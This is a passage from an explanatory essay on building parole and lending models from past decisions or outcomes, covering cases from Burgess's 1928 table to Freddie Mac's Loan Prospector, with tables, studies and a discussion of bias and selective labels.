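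Researchers can use a board's records to study fairness in Wilkins's sense, which requires only comparing cases, but the records cannot show them what standard the board should apply. A model trained on the board's decisions can therefore make the board fairer without making it more just. It also makes the board fairer only with respect to the facts the model includes, so two forgers with the same score may still differ in a way that should affect the decision.

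Wilkins also thought, too optimistically, that a board that ignored race and balanced risk, seriousness and prison conduct was unlikely to be accused of racial bias. The score gives points for steady work, finishing school and having a family to return to, and racial groups can differ in all three because of discrimination elsewhere. The severity levels also preserve any past tendency to punish one group's typical crimes more harshly than another's.

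New York's parole board raised a similar objection when it adopted guidelines in the federal format in January 1978. Its members unanimously rejected the prediction device, according to the New York State Division of Parole's *An Overview of the Implementation of Parole Board Decision-Making Guidelines*. They believed such devices were culturally biased and too imprecise to show whether a particular person would reoffend. In place of the score they used criminal history, measured by earlier convictions, time in jail or prison, and crimes or violations while on probation or parole. The table no longer included school, work or family. The board meant the time ranges to reflect its past and present policies, so New York kept the decision label and dropped the outcome label.

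The board was right that it could learn little about any one person from the federal score. But rejecting a weak forecast doesn't give board members a better one, and many will still guess privately about risk. Hoffman and Beck compare the score to a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which can help someone decide whether to take an umbrella even though it may not rain. The charge of cultural bias is more serious for an item such as living with a spouse than for previous convictions. New York's members judged bias from their beliefs about such devices, but comparing the score's errors across groups would have been a better basis for the decision.

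New York also had trouble applying its table. Board members found that they could reasonably put the same crime at two or three severity levels, so in June 1978 they switched to a simpler scale based on the conviction, any weapon and contact with the victim. In the first half of 1979, only 51% of 2,784 initial release decisions fell within the table's ranges, even with two months' leeway at each end, and 34% fell below them. The federal figure was much higher, but New York left out cases in which the sentence had forced the result, while the federal board counted them as compliant.

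### Models of California's hearings

California's parole decisions are harder to put in a table because much of the evidence is conversation. Commissioners read the file, including a psychological risk score, and then question the candidate for two to three hours. They deliberate in private, but the hearing transcripts are public. In *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, Laqueur and Venancio used software to analyze more than 8,000 transcripts, covering all hearings from 2011 to 2014. A model can use the features that software extracts from a transcript to estimate the chance that the board would grant parole, which is E[S|X] in the notation used earlier.

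Hannah Laqueur and the legal scholar Ryan Copus have argued that such a model could reduce inconsistency, an idea they call synthetic crowdsourcing. Suppose two commissioners hear equal numbers of similar candidates, and one grants parole to 10% and the other to 40%. A model trained on both commissioners' decisions, without their names, estimates a 25% chance of parole for a typical candidate, whoever presides. With many commissioners, the estimate approximates the share who would have voted for release if all of them had heard the case. A board can then look for decisions that seem to have depended on which commissioner heard the case. As with any bootstrapped model, prejudices that the commissioners share would remain.

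If a model replaced the commissioners and followed the majority of their past decisions, it could refuse everyone in a group from which the board now releases 40%, like the decision model in the lending example. California scheduled 6,061 hearings in 2019 and granted parole in 1,184, or about 20%, so a program that always predicted "no grant" would have been right about four times in five. Laqueur and Copus do not propose replacing the commissioners. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023), which discusses a later New York study that used arrests as the label, reports that Laqueur and Copus want algorithms to diagnose problems in the parole system, not to decide who gets out.

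### The Recon approach

*The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail how a model of past decisions could help without making new ones. It proposes two steps, reconnaissance and reconsideration. Software first analyzes all the hearings to find which facts influence decisions, then picks out individual decisions that look odd so that a person can review them.

California is a good place for this because its existing checks cover grants of parole better than refusals. State law requires the board to grant parole normally and to refuse only when release would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. But the regulations list 15 vague factors, such as whether the crime showed "exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". The governor's staff reviews every grant but only a small fraction of refusals, and the courts overturn a refusal only if there is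 almost no evidence of danger. Someone who is wrongly refused may wait three to 15 years for another hearing.

The team obtained 35,105 hearing transcripts from 2007 to 2019, most of them 100 to 150 pages long. Earlier researchers read transcripts by hand and got through between about 100 and 750. The team plans to have software answer about 50 questions about each hearing, such as which programs the candidate completed and when the prison last recorded a disciplinary violation. Regressions and decision trees then show how much each fact seems to count toward the board's decision.

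To identify refusals for reconsideration, the software finds each candidate's "nearest neighbors", the earlier candidates whose recorded facts are most similar. In a hypothetical example from Bell and colleagues, the board grants parole to 90% of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programs and had no violations in five years. The software flags the other 10%, and a reviewer checks whether the transcript shows a good reason for the refusal. There is time for this in California because a refusal does not become final for 120 days. When the article appeared, this was still mostly a design. An early version of the comparison tool used 426 hearings that people had coded by hand, and the technology for flagging cases was unfinished.

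Bell and colleagues give three reasons for not automating the decision itself. First, a person facing more years in prison deserves a hearing from another human being. Second, parole involves several values, including proportionate punishment and the capacity to change, and a predictive tool measures only one of them. Third, human judgment can improve if people can see its patterns. The first reason applies to any model, however accurate. The second is an objection to risk scores and has less force against a model of the board's decisions, which would reflect all of the board's values, although not necessarily in the right proportions.

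Flagging unusual refusals can also widen a racial gap. Suppose the board grants parole to 60% of white candidates with a certain record and to 30% of Black candidates with the same record. Software that looks for unusual refusals will flag the white candidates, because refusal was the less likely result for them. It will pass over the Black candidates, whose refusals fit the pattern. Reviewers then reverse some of the flagged refusals, the software learns to flag similar cases, and the gap grows. Removing race from the data may not help if other facts are closely related to it. Bell and colleagues therefore insist on studying the whole system first. If they find a racial gap, they suggest flagging Black candidates whose expected result would change if they were not Black and everything else stayed the same.

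Research so far has linked parole decisions to several factors outside the legal criteria. Hong, a member of the Recon team, reports in a Stanford doctoral thesis that commissioners vary widely in how punitive they are, and that the choice of commissioner significantly affects the outcome. The quality of a candidate's lawyer and how much voice the candidate has in the hearing also predict the result after controlling for the facts of the case, and racial disparities limit both. Bell's earlier study found that candidates without a privately hired lawyer were less likely to get parole.

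Direct evidence about race is mixed. Bell's study of 426 hearings for people who committed their crimes when young found that Black candidates were more likely to be refused parole. Another study, of 754 California hearings, found no statistically significant effect of race. The result can depend heavily on which variables a study controls for. If Black candidates tend to have worse lawyers, a regression that controls for lawyer quality removes part of the disadvantage it is supposed to measure. The gap remains in the parole decisions, and a model trained on those decisions can learn it through the lawyer variable.

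Independent researchers can check for this only if they can get the data. *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* (Johnson, 2025), an article in a newspaper written by prisoners, describes a lawsuit alleging that the California corrections department blocked a request for records that would help show whether race and ethnicity affect decisions. Bell and colleagues eventually obtained their data through records requests and a lawsuit. Bell is now working with other researchers on transcripts from 2007 to the present, with funding from the Russell Sage Foundation.

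### Language models as parole deciders

A researcher can also ask a general-purpose language model for a recommendation on each case instead of training a model. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study published online in January, did this with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. It compared their recommendations with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug and violent offenses, with a focus on Israel. The recommendations matched the human decisions 56% to 68% of the time.

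Agreement of 56% on 150 cases is weak. Tossing a coin would produce about 50%, and the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points in either direction. As with underwriters, the rate should also be compared with the score for always giving the more common answer and with how often two human panels would agree on the same files.

The disagreements are more informative than the rate because they reflect a consistent "rehabilitative bias" that the pilot found in the models' recommendations. *Rehabilitation vs risk*, an analysis of 306 Israeli cases, found that rehabilitation-related factors alone could predict the recommendations of Israel's rehabilitation authority, while parole boards seemed to give similar weight to rehabilitation and risk. The language models may be closer to the authority than to the boards. Either way, a consistent bias is a policy in the bootstrapping sense, so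 averaging several answers from the same model would not remove it.

The lean also doesn't prove that the models were wrong. The boards may have been too cautious, but the selective labels problem makes that hard to check.

Language models seem to be more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied much less. This is partly because each judge had their own view of punishment, while the study tested only three families of models. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which is again a decision label. A parole board that used one language model for every case would probably treat similar applicants more alike, but it would also apply that model's bias to all of them.

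## Training a lending model on repayment

To train a model on repayment, a lender needs past loans whose outcomes it knows. It decides which of them count as bad, fits a model that estimates the chance that an applicant's loan would go bad, and sets the highest chance it will accept. Unlike a decision label, a repayment label takes years to become available, and the lender has considerable freedom in defining it.

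### What counts as a bad loan

Lenders typically count a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days behind within 24 months. A 30-day limit would include many people who forgot a payment and soon caught up. If lenders counted only the debts they had given up on collecting, they would have few bad loans to learn from. Some builders leave the cases in between out of the training data, such as borrowers who reached 60 days late and then recovered. Those borrowers still belong in the test data, because the lender can't recognize them when they apply.

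The 24 months are the observation window. A short window misses later defaults, while a long one means the model learns from old loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied car loans from a large US lender and found that the risk of default started low, rose quickly until about 24 months after the loan and then fell. A 24-month window would catch the worst period on those loans but miss a long tail of later defaults.

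Every loan in the training data must have been observed for the full window. Labeling a six-month-old loan as good because it has no missed payments yet would teach the model that recent borrowers are unusually safe. The label also counts loans paid off early as good, although the lender earned less interest on them than it had planned. Among the car loans whose full term had passed, borrowers had paid off more than half ahead of schedule.

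### Scorecards and other models

The traditional model is a scorecard, which adds up points for recorded facts, as the parole board's Salient Factor Score does. Builders usually get the points from a logistic regression, which has the form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of default, each x is a recorded fact, and training sets the weights b. The builder can then rescale the weights to whole numbers so an employee can calculate a score by hand.

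Freddie Mac, which like Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, produced a one-page scorecard of this kind in the 1990s, the Gold Measure Worksheet. It drew on models of past defaults. More points meant more risk, and a loan passed with 15 or fewer. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, use it to score three hypothetical loans:

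| Recorded fact | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| Credit score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Months of payments in reserve | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | fixed (0) | fixed (0) | adjustable (+6) |
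| Total | 14, pass | 17, fail | 15, pass |

Borrower A passes despite spending more than half of their income on debt, while borrower B fails despite spending less than a third. Foote and colleagues conclude that the worksheet gives the debt-to-income ratio little weight. That is hard to reconcile with the 30 points, the largest number in the table. The bigger change was that a high ratio no longer ruled out an applicant, because an excellent credit score could offset enough of it.

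A machine-learning model can also find combinations of factors that a simple scorecard misses, such as a late payment that matters only for people with short credit histories. To project how unfinished car loans would turn out, Jansen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a neural network and a model combining all three. They had more than 15 years of past loans, and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. The combined model did best, with an AUC of 0.71. Given one loan that defaulted and one that didn't, it rates the defaulted loan as riskier 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a good model is therefore wrong about many individual borrowers.

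A builder should also test the model on loans made later than any in the training data. If the training and test loans come from the same years, the test can't show how the model performs when conditions change.

### Setting the cut-off

Suppose the lender gains G on a good loan and loses L on a bad one. If the chance of default is p, the expected profit is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when p is below G / (G + L), the break-even default probability. With the $1,000 gain and $6,000 loss from the example of 100 applications, the break-even probability is 1,000/7,000, or about 14.3%.

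| Chance of default | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|
| 2% | $860 |
| 5% | $650 |
| 10% | $300 |
| 14.3% | $0 |
| 20% | −$400 |

The cut-off applies to each applicant, not to the lender's average. A lender with 100 borrowers at each of the 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% levels has an average default rate of 9.25%, well below break-even, and expects to make $141,000. If it turned down the 100 riskiest applicants, it would expect to make $181,000.

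The break-even default rate also depends on the price of the loan. If the lender could earn another $500 on each good loan, the break-even rate would rise to 1,500/7,500, or 20%. A higher interest rate may itself cause some defaults, which would make the real gain smaller. Lenders make money from risky borrowers by charging high prices. Among the car loans whose full term had passed, about 32% had defaulted, but Jansen and colleagues still put the profit at 27% of the money invested. The average interest rate was about 19%, and the lender could repossess and sell the cars.

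Fixed values for G and L are a simplification, since a borrower who stops paying in month 3 costs more than one who stops in month 40. Jansen and colleagues instead estimate a separate chance of default, q, for each month:

expected profit = sum over months of q × (payments before default + recovery) + (1 − sum of q) × all payments − amount invested

All the payments and recoveries are in present value, which gives later money less weight.

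Either calculation needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If the model predicts a 10% default rate for applicants who actually default 20% of the time, the lender expects to make $300 on each loan but loses $400 on average. The builder should therefore compare predicted and actual default rates within each band of scores. That check covers only people who got loans. Estimating the risk of refused applicants takes separate methods, known as reject inference.

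### Loan Prospector against Desktop Underwriter

In the mid-1990s, US mortgage lenders began using two rival programs, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. Only one of them applied new rules informed by repayment data. Both companies bought only loans that met their standards. Before the 1990s, those standards consisted largely of "knock-out rules", which set maximums for figures such as the debt-to-income ratio, according to a history of underwriting from Duke University.

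Loan Prospector replaced many of these limits with rules that drew on the performance of past loans. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, which people had written from experience, not by fitting a model to underwriters' decisions. Comparing the two programs therefore shows what happens when repayment data replace expert rules, but it gives only indirect evidence about training a model on past human decisions.

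*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, revised May 2026) uses this difference as a natural experiment. Neither company accepted the other program's approvals, and a lender that ran both had to pay both sets of fees. Loan Prospector alone cost about $400 per approval in late 1995. Most lenders therefore picked one program, usually that of the company that already bought more of their loans. Because this choice had little to do with the new rules or local housing markets, it was close to arbitrary for the experiment.

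Lenders didn't choose their program at random, though. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no other lender characteristic that clearly predicted the choice, but with only 27 lenders they could easily have missed one. It is more reassuring that their results barely change when they use each lender's main buyer in 1992 to predict which program it would adopt.

They compared loans from the two groups of lenders before and after 1994, when the programs came into use. Each comparison was between borrowers in the same ZIP code, income group and year whose loans went to the same type of buyer. The study stops in 1996 because Desktop Underwriter adopted similar rules around 1997.

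Before the change, about 22% of loans were for more than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. Loan Prospector raised that share by about two percentage points, or roughly 10%, and increased the average loan by about 5% of a year's income. The effect was close to zero for government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, where other limits still applied. This is good evidence that the new rules caused the increase, rather than some other habit of these lenders.

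Loan Prospector's early users also closed loans 3.6 days faster and refused them 11.3 days faster than similar lenders that used neither program. Desktop Underwriter's users saved slightly less time. Lenders could therefore get most of the time savings by automating the old rules, but the larger loans came from the new rules.

The mortgage data contain no repayment histories, so the comparison shows that borrowers got more credit but not whether they could afford it.

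### Why debt-to-income limits loosened

Manual guidelines usually limited debt payments to 36% of income, but Loan Prospector sometimes accepted as much as 72%. Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would have taken nearly 45% of her income. Many lenders would have refused her, but automated underwriting approved her in three days.

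The rules changed because the debt-to-income ratio turned out to be a weak predictor of default. Foote and colleagues explain this with the "double-trigger" theory, in which homeowners default when they lose income, for example through illness or unemployment, and also owe more on the mortgage than the home is worth, so selling it won't clear the debt. A large down payment makes it less likely that they will owe more than the home is worth, and a good credit score suggests a steady job or savings. A low debt-to-income ratio helps much less, because someone who loses all their income can't make the payments whether they used to take 25% of it or 45%.

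Research in the 1990s found that borrowers with credit scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660. But a 1996 Federal Reserve study found that the debt-to-income ratio was at best weakly related to default after accounting for other factors.

Foote and colleagues do not discuss the selective labels problem in this evidence. Lenders had mostly approved applicants with high ratios only if they had some other strength, which was not always recorded, so high ratios may have looked safer than they would be among applicants in general. This matters more as a lender moves away from its old rules. At first, Loan Prospector generally accepted high ratios only alongside strong credit, a large down payment or savings, but by 1999 both companies seem to have allowed them much more widely.

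### The argument over house prices

If a program lets people borrow more, they can bid more for houses. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices rose faster where Loan Prospector's early users had a larger share of the market. Where that share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) larger, prices were about 1.8% higher by 1996. Before the programs arrived, prices in these areas had followed the same trend as elsewhere.

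They then estimate that national house prices would have risen 16% between 1993 and 2005 if every later adopter had had the same effect. If that estimate is right, a change in how lenders predicted default contributed to the early housing boom.

Foote and colleagues agree that the new models loosened income limits in the 1990s, but think the effect on the housing market was modest. They reason that if lenders relax income limits, people with low current incomes should gain most, and the difference in size between their mortgages and richer people's should shrink. It did shrink in the 1990s, when young people with some college education bought homes sooner. But during the boom of the 2000s, mortgages grew at about the same rate across all income groups, which they attribute to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

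Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that Loan Prospector increased borrowing at every income level, so a boom it helped cause would not necessarily have favored poorer borrowers. They add that lenders adopted the programs gradually. The two programs handled less than a quarter of eligible loans in early 1997 and just over 60% in 2001, which fits the timing of the price rise better than a sudden switch in 1995 would. However, their estimates for separate income groups are too imprecise to rule out sizable differences.

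The local result is convincing, but the national figure is much less so, because it assumes that late adopters had the same effect as the first few and that the whole country could borrow more without pushing up interest rates. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan call these assumptions strong. The local result still matters to model builders, because a lender's model of default treats house prices as given. If many lenders loosen their rules together, they may push up the prices that make their loans look safe.

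When lenders share a program, any mistake in it also spreads widely. House prices in different counties moved more closely together when their lenders used Loan Prospector. In 2023, about two-thirds of new US mortgages went through one of the two companies' systems.

### Freddie Mac's underwriters against its models

Freddie Mac was able to compare people and models on the same loans. Sometime after 1994, it bought about 1,000 mortgages from one lender and then found that many seemed to fall outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the Gold Measure Worksheet in a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. About half the loans were rated good enough to buy under each method, but they were often different loans.

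Over the next three years, foreclosures were almost three times as common among the loans that failed the worksheet as among those that passed. Loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they accepted. Freddie Mac later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the loans as well. The delinquency figures below count loans 90 days late, with 1.00 as the average for the whole group:

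| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency among accepted | Delinquency among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 | 87.3% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

Loans that only the underwriters accepted went bad more than eight times as often as loans that only the 1995 model accepted. The 2000 version accepted far more loans than the underwriters had, and those loans still performed better. In this case, a model informed by repayment increased access to loans and lowered the default rate.

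Freddie Mac already owned all the loans in this test, so it could see what happened to the ones its reviewers would have refused, which is rarely possible. But the lender's own underwriters had approved every loan before Freddie Mac bought it. They had presumably already turned down the applicants any experienced person would refuse, leaving Freddie Mac's reviewers fewer bad loans to find. The result shows that a second human review added almost nothing, but it probably understates what the first one achieved.

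### A randomized experiment with car loans

The strongest comparison comes from the car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied. From 2013 it randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or a program. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans. The underwriters used guidelines that sorted applicants into price tiers. The program applied a regression equation for default risk to each applicant's details.

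| Result | Program compared with humans |
|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 2.7 percentage points higher (humans earned 26.4%) |
| Default rate | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

In relative terms, profit was 10.2% higher and defaults were 6.8% lower. Most of the loans hadn't reached the end of their term, so their profits were partly projected. Among the nearly 19,000 that had, the gain was similar, at 2.5 points.

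*Rise of the Machines* reports that humans and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the program did better on risky and complicated ones. This contradicts the usual assumption that software can handle routine cases but difficult ones need a person.

Part of the program's advantage came from the underwriters' incentives and had little to do with prediction. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and human-underwritten loans clustered just below that limit. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who wanted to win one could offer a risky borrower a good rate just under the limit without asking for an exception. After three years, the program's loans just under the limit had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the humans' loans. The underwriters did this consistently, so a model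 trained on their decisions would probably have copied the habit.

The experiment randomized applications, but the main results compare loans. The borrowers in the two groups may have differed, depending on whom the underwriter or program approved and which offers the dealers accepted. The figures therefore measure the whole process of choosing and pricing loans, which is what the lender cares about. They don't show whether the program gave more people credit. The program's borrowers also paid more for their loans. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the underwriters' decisions. In Goldberg's study of psychologists, that kind of model was more accurate than the experts but less accurate than a model trained on outcomes, and the same might have happened here.

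### When the economy changes

The loans Jansen and colleagues studied all date from before the pandemic. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examines automated car lending after the pandemic began. Some lenders were noticeably more likely to automate a decision when the applicant's credit score was above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise much alike, so comparing their loans gives a fair test of automation. In normal times the two groups defaulted at about the same rate, but once the pandemic started, the automated loans did worse.

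Khoei finds that human underwriters responded by making smaller, shorter loans. They may also have discounted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated, and expected layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. Results at fully automated lenders also worsened relative to those at lenders that used both automated and human underwriting, mainly among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. The program in the car-loan experiment did best on those same borrowers. Higher interest rates on automated loans, rather than bad predictions, may have caused some of the additional defaults.

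GE's mortgage insurers had warned about this weakness when they chose expert judgment over a statistical score for GENIUS. The observation window makes it worse, because a model built in early 2020 with a 24-month window could not have learned from any loan made after early 2018. A lender can't shorten that delay much, but it can watch early missed payments, lower the cut-off by hand when conditions change, and keep enough underwriters to take over some of the work. In 2020, lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more cases to people because they didn't have the staff.

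### Effects on lower-income applicants

Better predictions don't guarantee wider access. Collins, Harvey and Nigro, in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, examined 2,266 applications for home improvement loans at one bank in 1996. They compared refusal rates for applicants below and above the area's median income, keeping the overall refusal rate at about 42%:

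| Basis for the decision | Additional refusals among lower-income applicants |
|---|---|
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 percentage points |
| A general credit score alone | 11.4 points |
| The bank's own scorecard alone | 30.8 points |
| A model of human judgment | 13.0 points |

The bank's repayment scorecard and the model of underwriters' judgment used different facts, so comparing them doesn't establish that a repayment score is harder on poorer applicants. The scorecard included income and the applicant's highest credit limit, while the model of underwriters used the general credit score, past payment problems and whether the applicant was already a customer.

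Collins, Harvey and Nigro also fitted a model to the bank's decisions using the scorecard's ten facts, and the gap was 24.7 points. When they removed income, the credit limit and the number of inquiries from finance companies, the gap fell to 14.4 points. Much of the difference therefore came from the choice of facts, not from the label. They had no repayment data, so they could not tell whether those three facts helped the bank avoid defaults or only kept poorer applicants out.

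## Training a parole model on recidivism

Statistical prediction of parole outcomes began in Illinois after a scandal. Inmates killed a deputy warden during a prison escape in 1926, and police then found letters revealing a scheme to sell parole for cash and political favors. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes how the governor responded by appointing a commission of independent experts. One of them, the sociologist Ernest Burgess, produced a prediction table for the commission's 1928 report.

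### Burgess's table

Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and compared those who violated parole with those who didn't. He used 21 factors, including the type of offense, work record and age. A man earned one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. Burgess then worked out the violation rate at each level of the total score, so a board could look up the rate for a new applicant.

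An invented example with three factors shows the method. Suppose 250 of 1,000 past parolees violated parole, an average of 25%:

| Factor | Violation rate in the favorable group (1 point) | Violation rate in the other group (0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady work before prison | 60 of 400, or 15% | 190 of 600, or 32% |
| No earlier convictions | 90 of 500, or 18% | 160 of 500, or 32% |
| No punishments in prison | 140 of 700, or 20% | 110 of 300, or 37% |

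Adding up each man's points might give this table:

| Score | Parolees | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| 1 | 350 | 110 | 31% |
| 2 | 400 | 72 | 18% |
| 3 | 150 | 12 | 8% |

A new applicant who had steady work and no punishments in prison, but has an earlier conviction, scores 2. The board would estimate an 18% chance of a violation.

The method gives every factor the same weight, however well the factor predicts, and if two factors largely measure the same thing, that thing is counted twice. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Dawes later found that equal weights worked well for graduate admissions. The table also needs testing on other parolees, because some groups will have low violation rates only by luck.

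### The ideas behind the factors

Training a model on outcomes doesn't keep prejudice out of it if the features contain prejudice. Burgess used real outcomes as his label, but several of his factors were officials' opinions of the men, including "social type" (such as ne'er-do-well, gangster or hobo), race or nationality, and "mental age". His notes show that two of the neighborhood categories were explicitly Black. In a 1931 tool, Clark Tibbitts, who had worked on Burgess's study, counted being Black as a "black mark".

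Stevenson and Cox trace these tools to eugenic criminology, the belief that an inherently inferior class of people commits most crime. Its followers wanted prisons to release "normal" offenders early and hold supposed born criminals for as long as possible, and a score could help tell them apart. The evidence for this link is strongest for Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, who developed prediction methods at Harvard and believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies. It is more circumstantial for Burgess. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote praised a leading eugenicist, but he wrote little about biology and mostly studied the effects of social conditions. Stevenson and Cox accept that these origins don't automatically discredit the risk scores that courts and boards use today.

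Almost all of Burgess's facts dated from around the time of sentencing, and only the man's record of punishment in prison could reflect reform. Someone who changed completely during a ten-year sentence would therefore keep nearly the same score. Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, wanted to measure changes in prisoners' attitudes instead. He and Nathan Leopold, a convicted murderer, also tried to predict success on parole from fellow inmates' hunches.

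Illinois began using a version of Burgess's table in 1933, and it was the only state with a parole prediction tool until the 1960s.

### Pennsylvania's forecasts

Without such a tool, a board must rely on its own predictions. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) compared the predictions of parole officials in Pennsylvania with what people did after release and found almost no relationship. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials, because the board had presumably already refused parole to many of the people who worried them most.

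Pennsylvania's parole board later began using machine-learning forecasts, which the criminologist Richard Berk evaluated in *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (2017). The model predicted whether each applicant would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for some other crime, or not arrested at all. The board decided which crimes counted as violent. The model was a random forest, in which each decision tree voted for one of the three outcomes.

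Board members also decided how much worse one kind of mistake was than another. Suppose a board thinks that missing a future violent arrest is k times as bad as wrongly predicting one. By the same reasoning as a lender's break-even point, the model should then forecast violence when its probability is above 1 / (k + 1). The ratios below are examples, not the ones Pennsylvania chose:

| How much worse a missed violent arrest is (k) | Forecast violence when its chance is above |
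|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |

With a ratio of 10, the model would put someone with a 10% chance of being arrested for a violent crime in the violent group, although nine out of ten such people would not be arrested for one. That follows from the board's own values, but a member who reads "violent" on a forecast could easily think violence is likely.

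With three groups, the board has to compare more kinds of mistake. A common way to build the ratios into a random forest is to train each tree on a sample that overrepresents the most harmful outcome. The trees' votes are then not ordinary probabilities. A group can also win without a majority, for example with 40% of the votes against 35% and 25%. Berk therefore used the votes to calculate each forecast's reliability, which the board could see along with the forecast.

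Members were skeptical at first. According to Berk, they soon came around because the forecasts were much more accurate than the standard risk scales they had been using. The forecast remained one of many things they considered.

Some forecasts reached the board too late for the hearing, which created something close to a randomized experiment. Berk could compare decisions members made with a forecast to decisions they made without one, and he had forecasts for both groups. The forecasts had no apparent effect on the overall release rate, but they seemed to change which people the board released. The forecasts' distinction between violent and nonviolent crime mattered because members could not have used a forecast of arrests in general to treat a likely shoplifter differently from a likely robber.

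Berk checked whether the trend in later arrests changed around the date when the forecasts came into use. On balance, arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes appeared to fall. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of release decisions, because anything else that changed at about the same time could have contributed. A reviewer suggested the state's Justice Reinvestment Initiative as one possibility. Berk also notes that introducing the forecasts may have taught members more about risk assessment, so part of the benefit may have come from what they learned.

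### How many more people New York could have released

Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus's *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022) used a risk model to evaluate the New York parole board's past decisions rather than to guide new ones. In 2011, the state changed its law so that parole decisions would center on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted a commercial risk score, COMPAS. Critics said the board still denied parole to many low-risk people because of their original crimes. Laqueur and Copus estimated how far the board's decisions were from the ones it would have made on risk alone.

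The researchers trained two models on data from 4,168 Black, Hispanic and white men who left prison on parole between 2012 and 2015. One predicted any arrest within three years and the other an arrest for a violent felony. Both used 91 variables, including age, sentence, time in prison and earlier arrests.

Each model combined several methods, mainly a random forest, a regression that drops unhelpful variables, and a method that adds up many small decision trees. Laqueur and Copus split the data into ten parts, trained the methods on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this for every part. They then weighted the methods to give the smallest overall error. The model for any arrest had an AUC of 0.79, and the model for violent felonies had an AUC of 0.72. AUC measures how well a model ranks men by risk, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

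The models included race, which the board cannot legally consider. Laqueur and Copus argue that including race can make an evaluation fairer. If biased policing has given Black men longer arrest records, the same record is weaker evidence about a Black man than about a white man, and a model without race can't adjust for that. Leaving race out gave similar results.

They then ranked everyone who had a hearing from lowest to highest predicted risk and imagined that the board had released people in that order. For men it had actually released, they used the real outcomes, and for the others they used the models' predictions. In case those predictions were too optimistic, they repeated the calculation with the refused men's risk set at up to twice the predicted level. The results for 2015 were:

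| Measure | Actual decisions | Risk-based, if the predictions are right | Risk-based, if refused men are twice as risky as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher than before | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest within three years, with the same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest within three years, with the same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

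The gains are large because the board's decisions had little to do with predicted risk. The men it refused had about the same range of predicted risks as those it released. A board that cared only about future violence would have worried much more about burglars than murderers. Among men on parole, about 1% of those imprisoned for second-degree murder were arrested again for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those imprisoned for third-degree burglary.

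The arrest rates in the first row are shares of the people released, so the number of arrests would still rise. Out of 1,000 applicants, the actual board released about 200, and police arrested about 66 of them within three years. Releasing 490 people with the same 33% arrest rate would lead to about 162 arrests. Most of the additional people released would have left prison eventually, and some of those arrests would have happened later anyway, but a board that cares about crime over the next three years has to take the additional arrests into account.

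The board could also have eliminated racial differences in release rates while changing the maximum release rate by less than 1%. By 2018 it was releasing 43% of applicants, but Laqueur and Copus estimate that it could still have released almost 50% more applicants without raising arrest rates, even if the refused men were twice as risky as predicted.

### Checking the men New York refused

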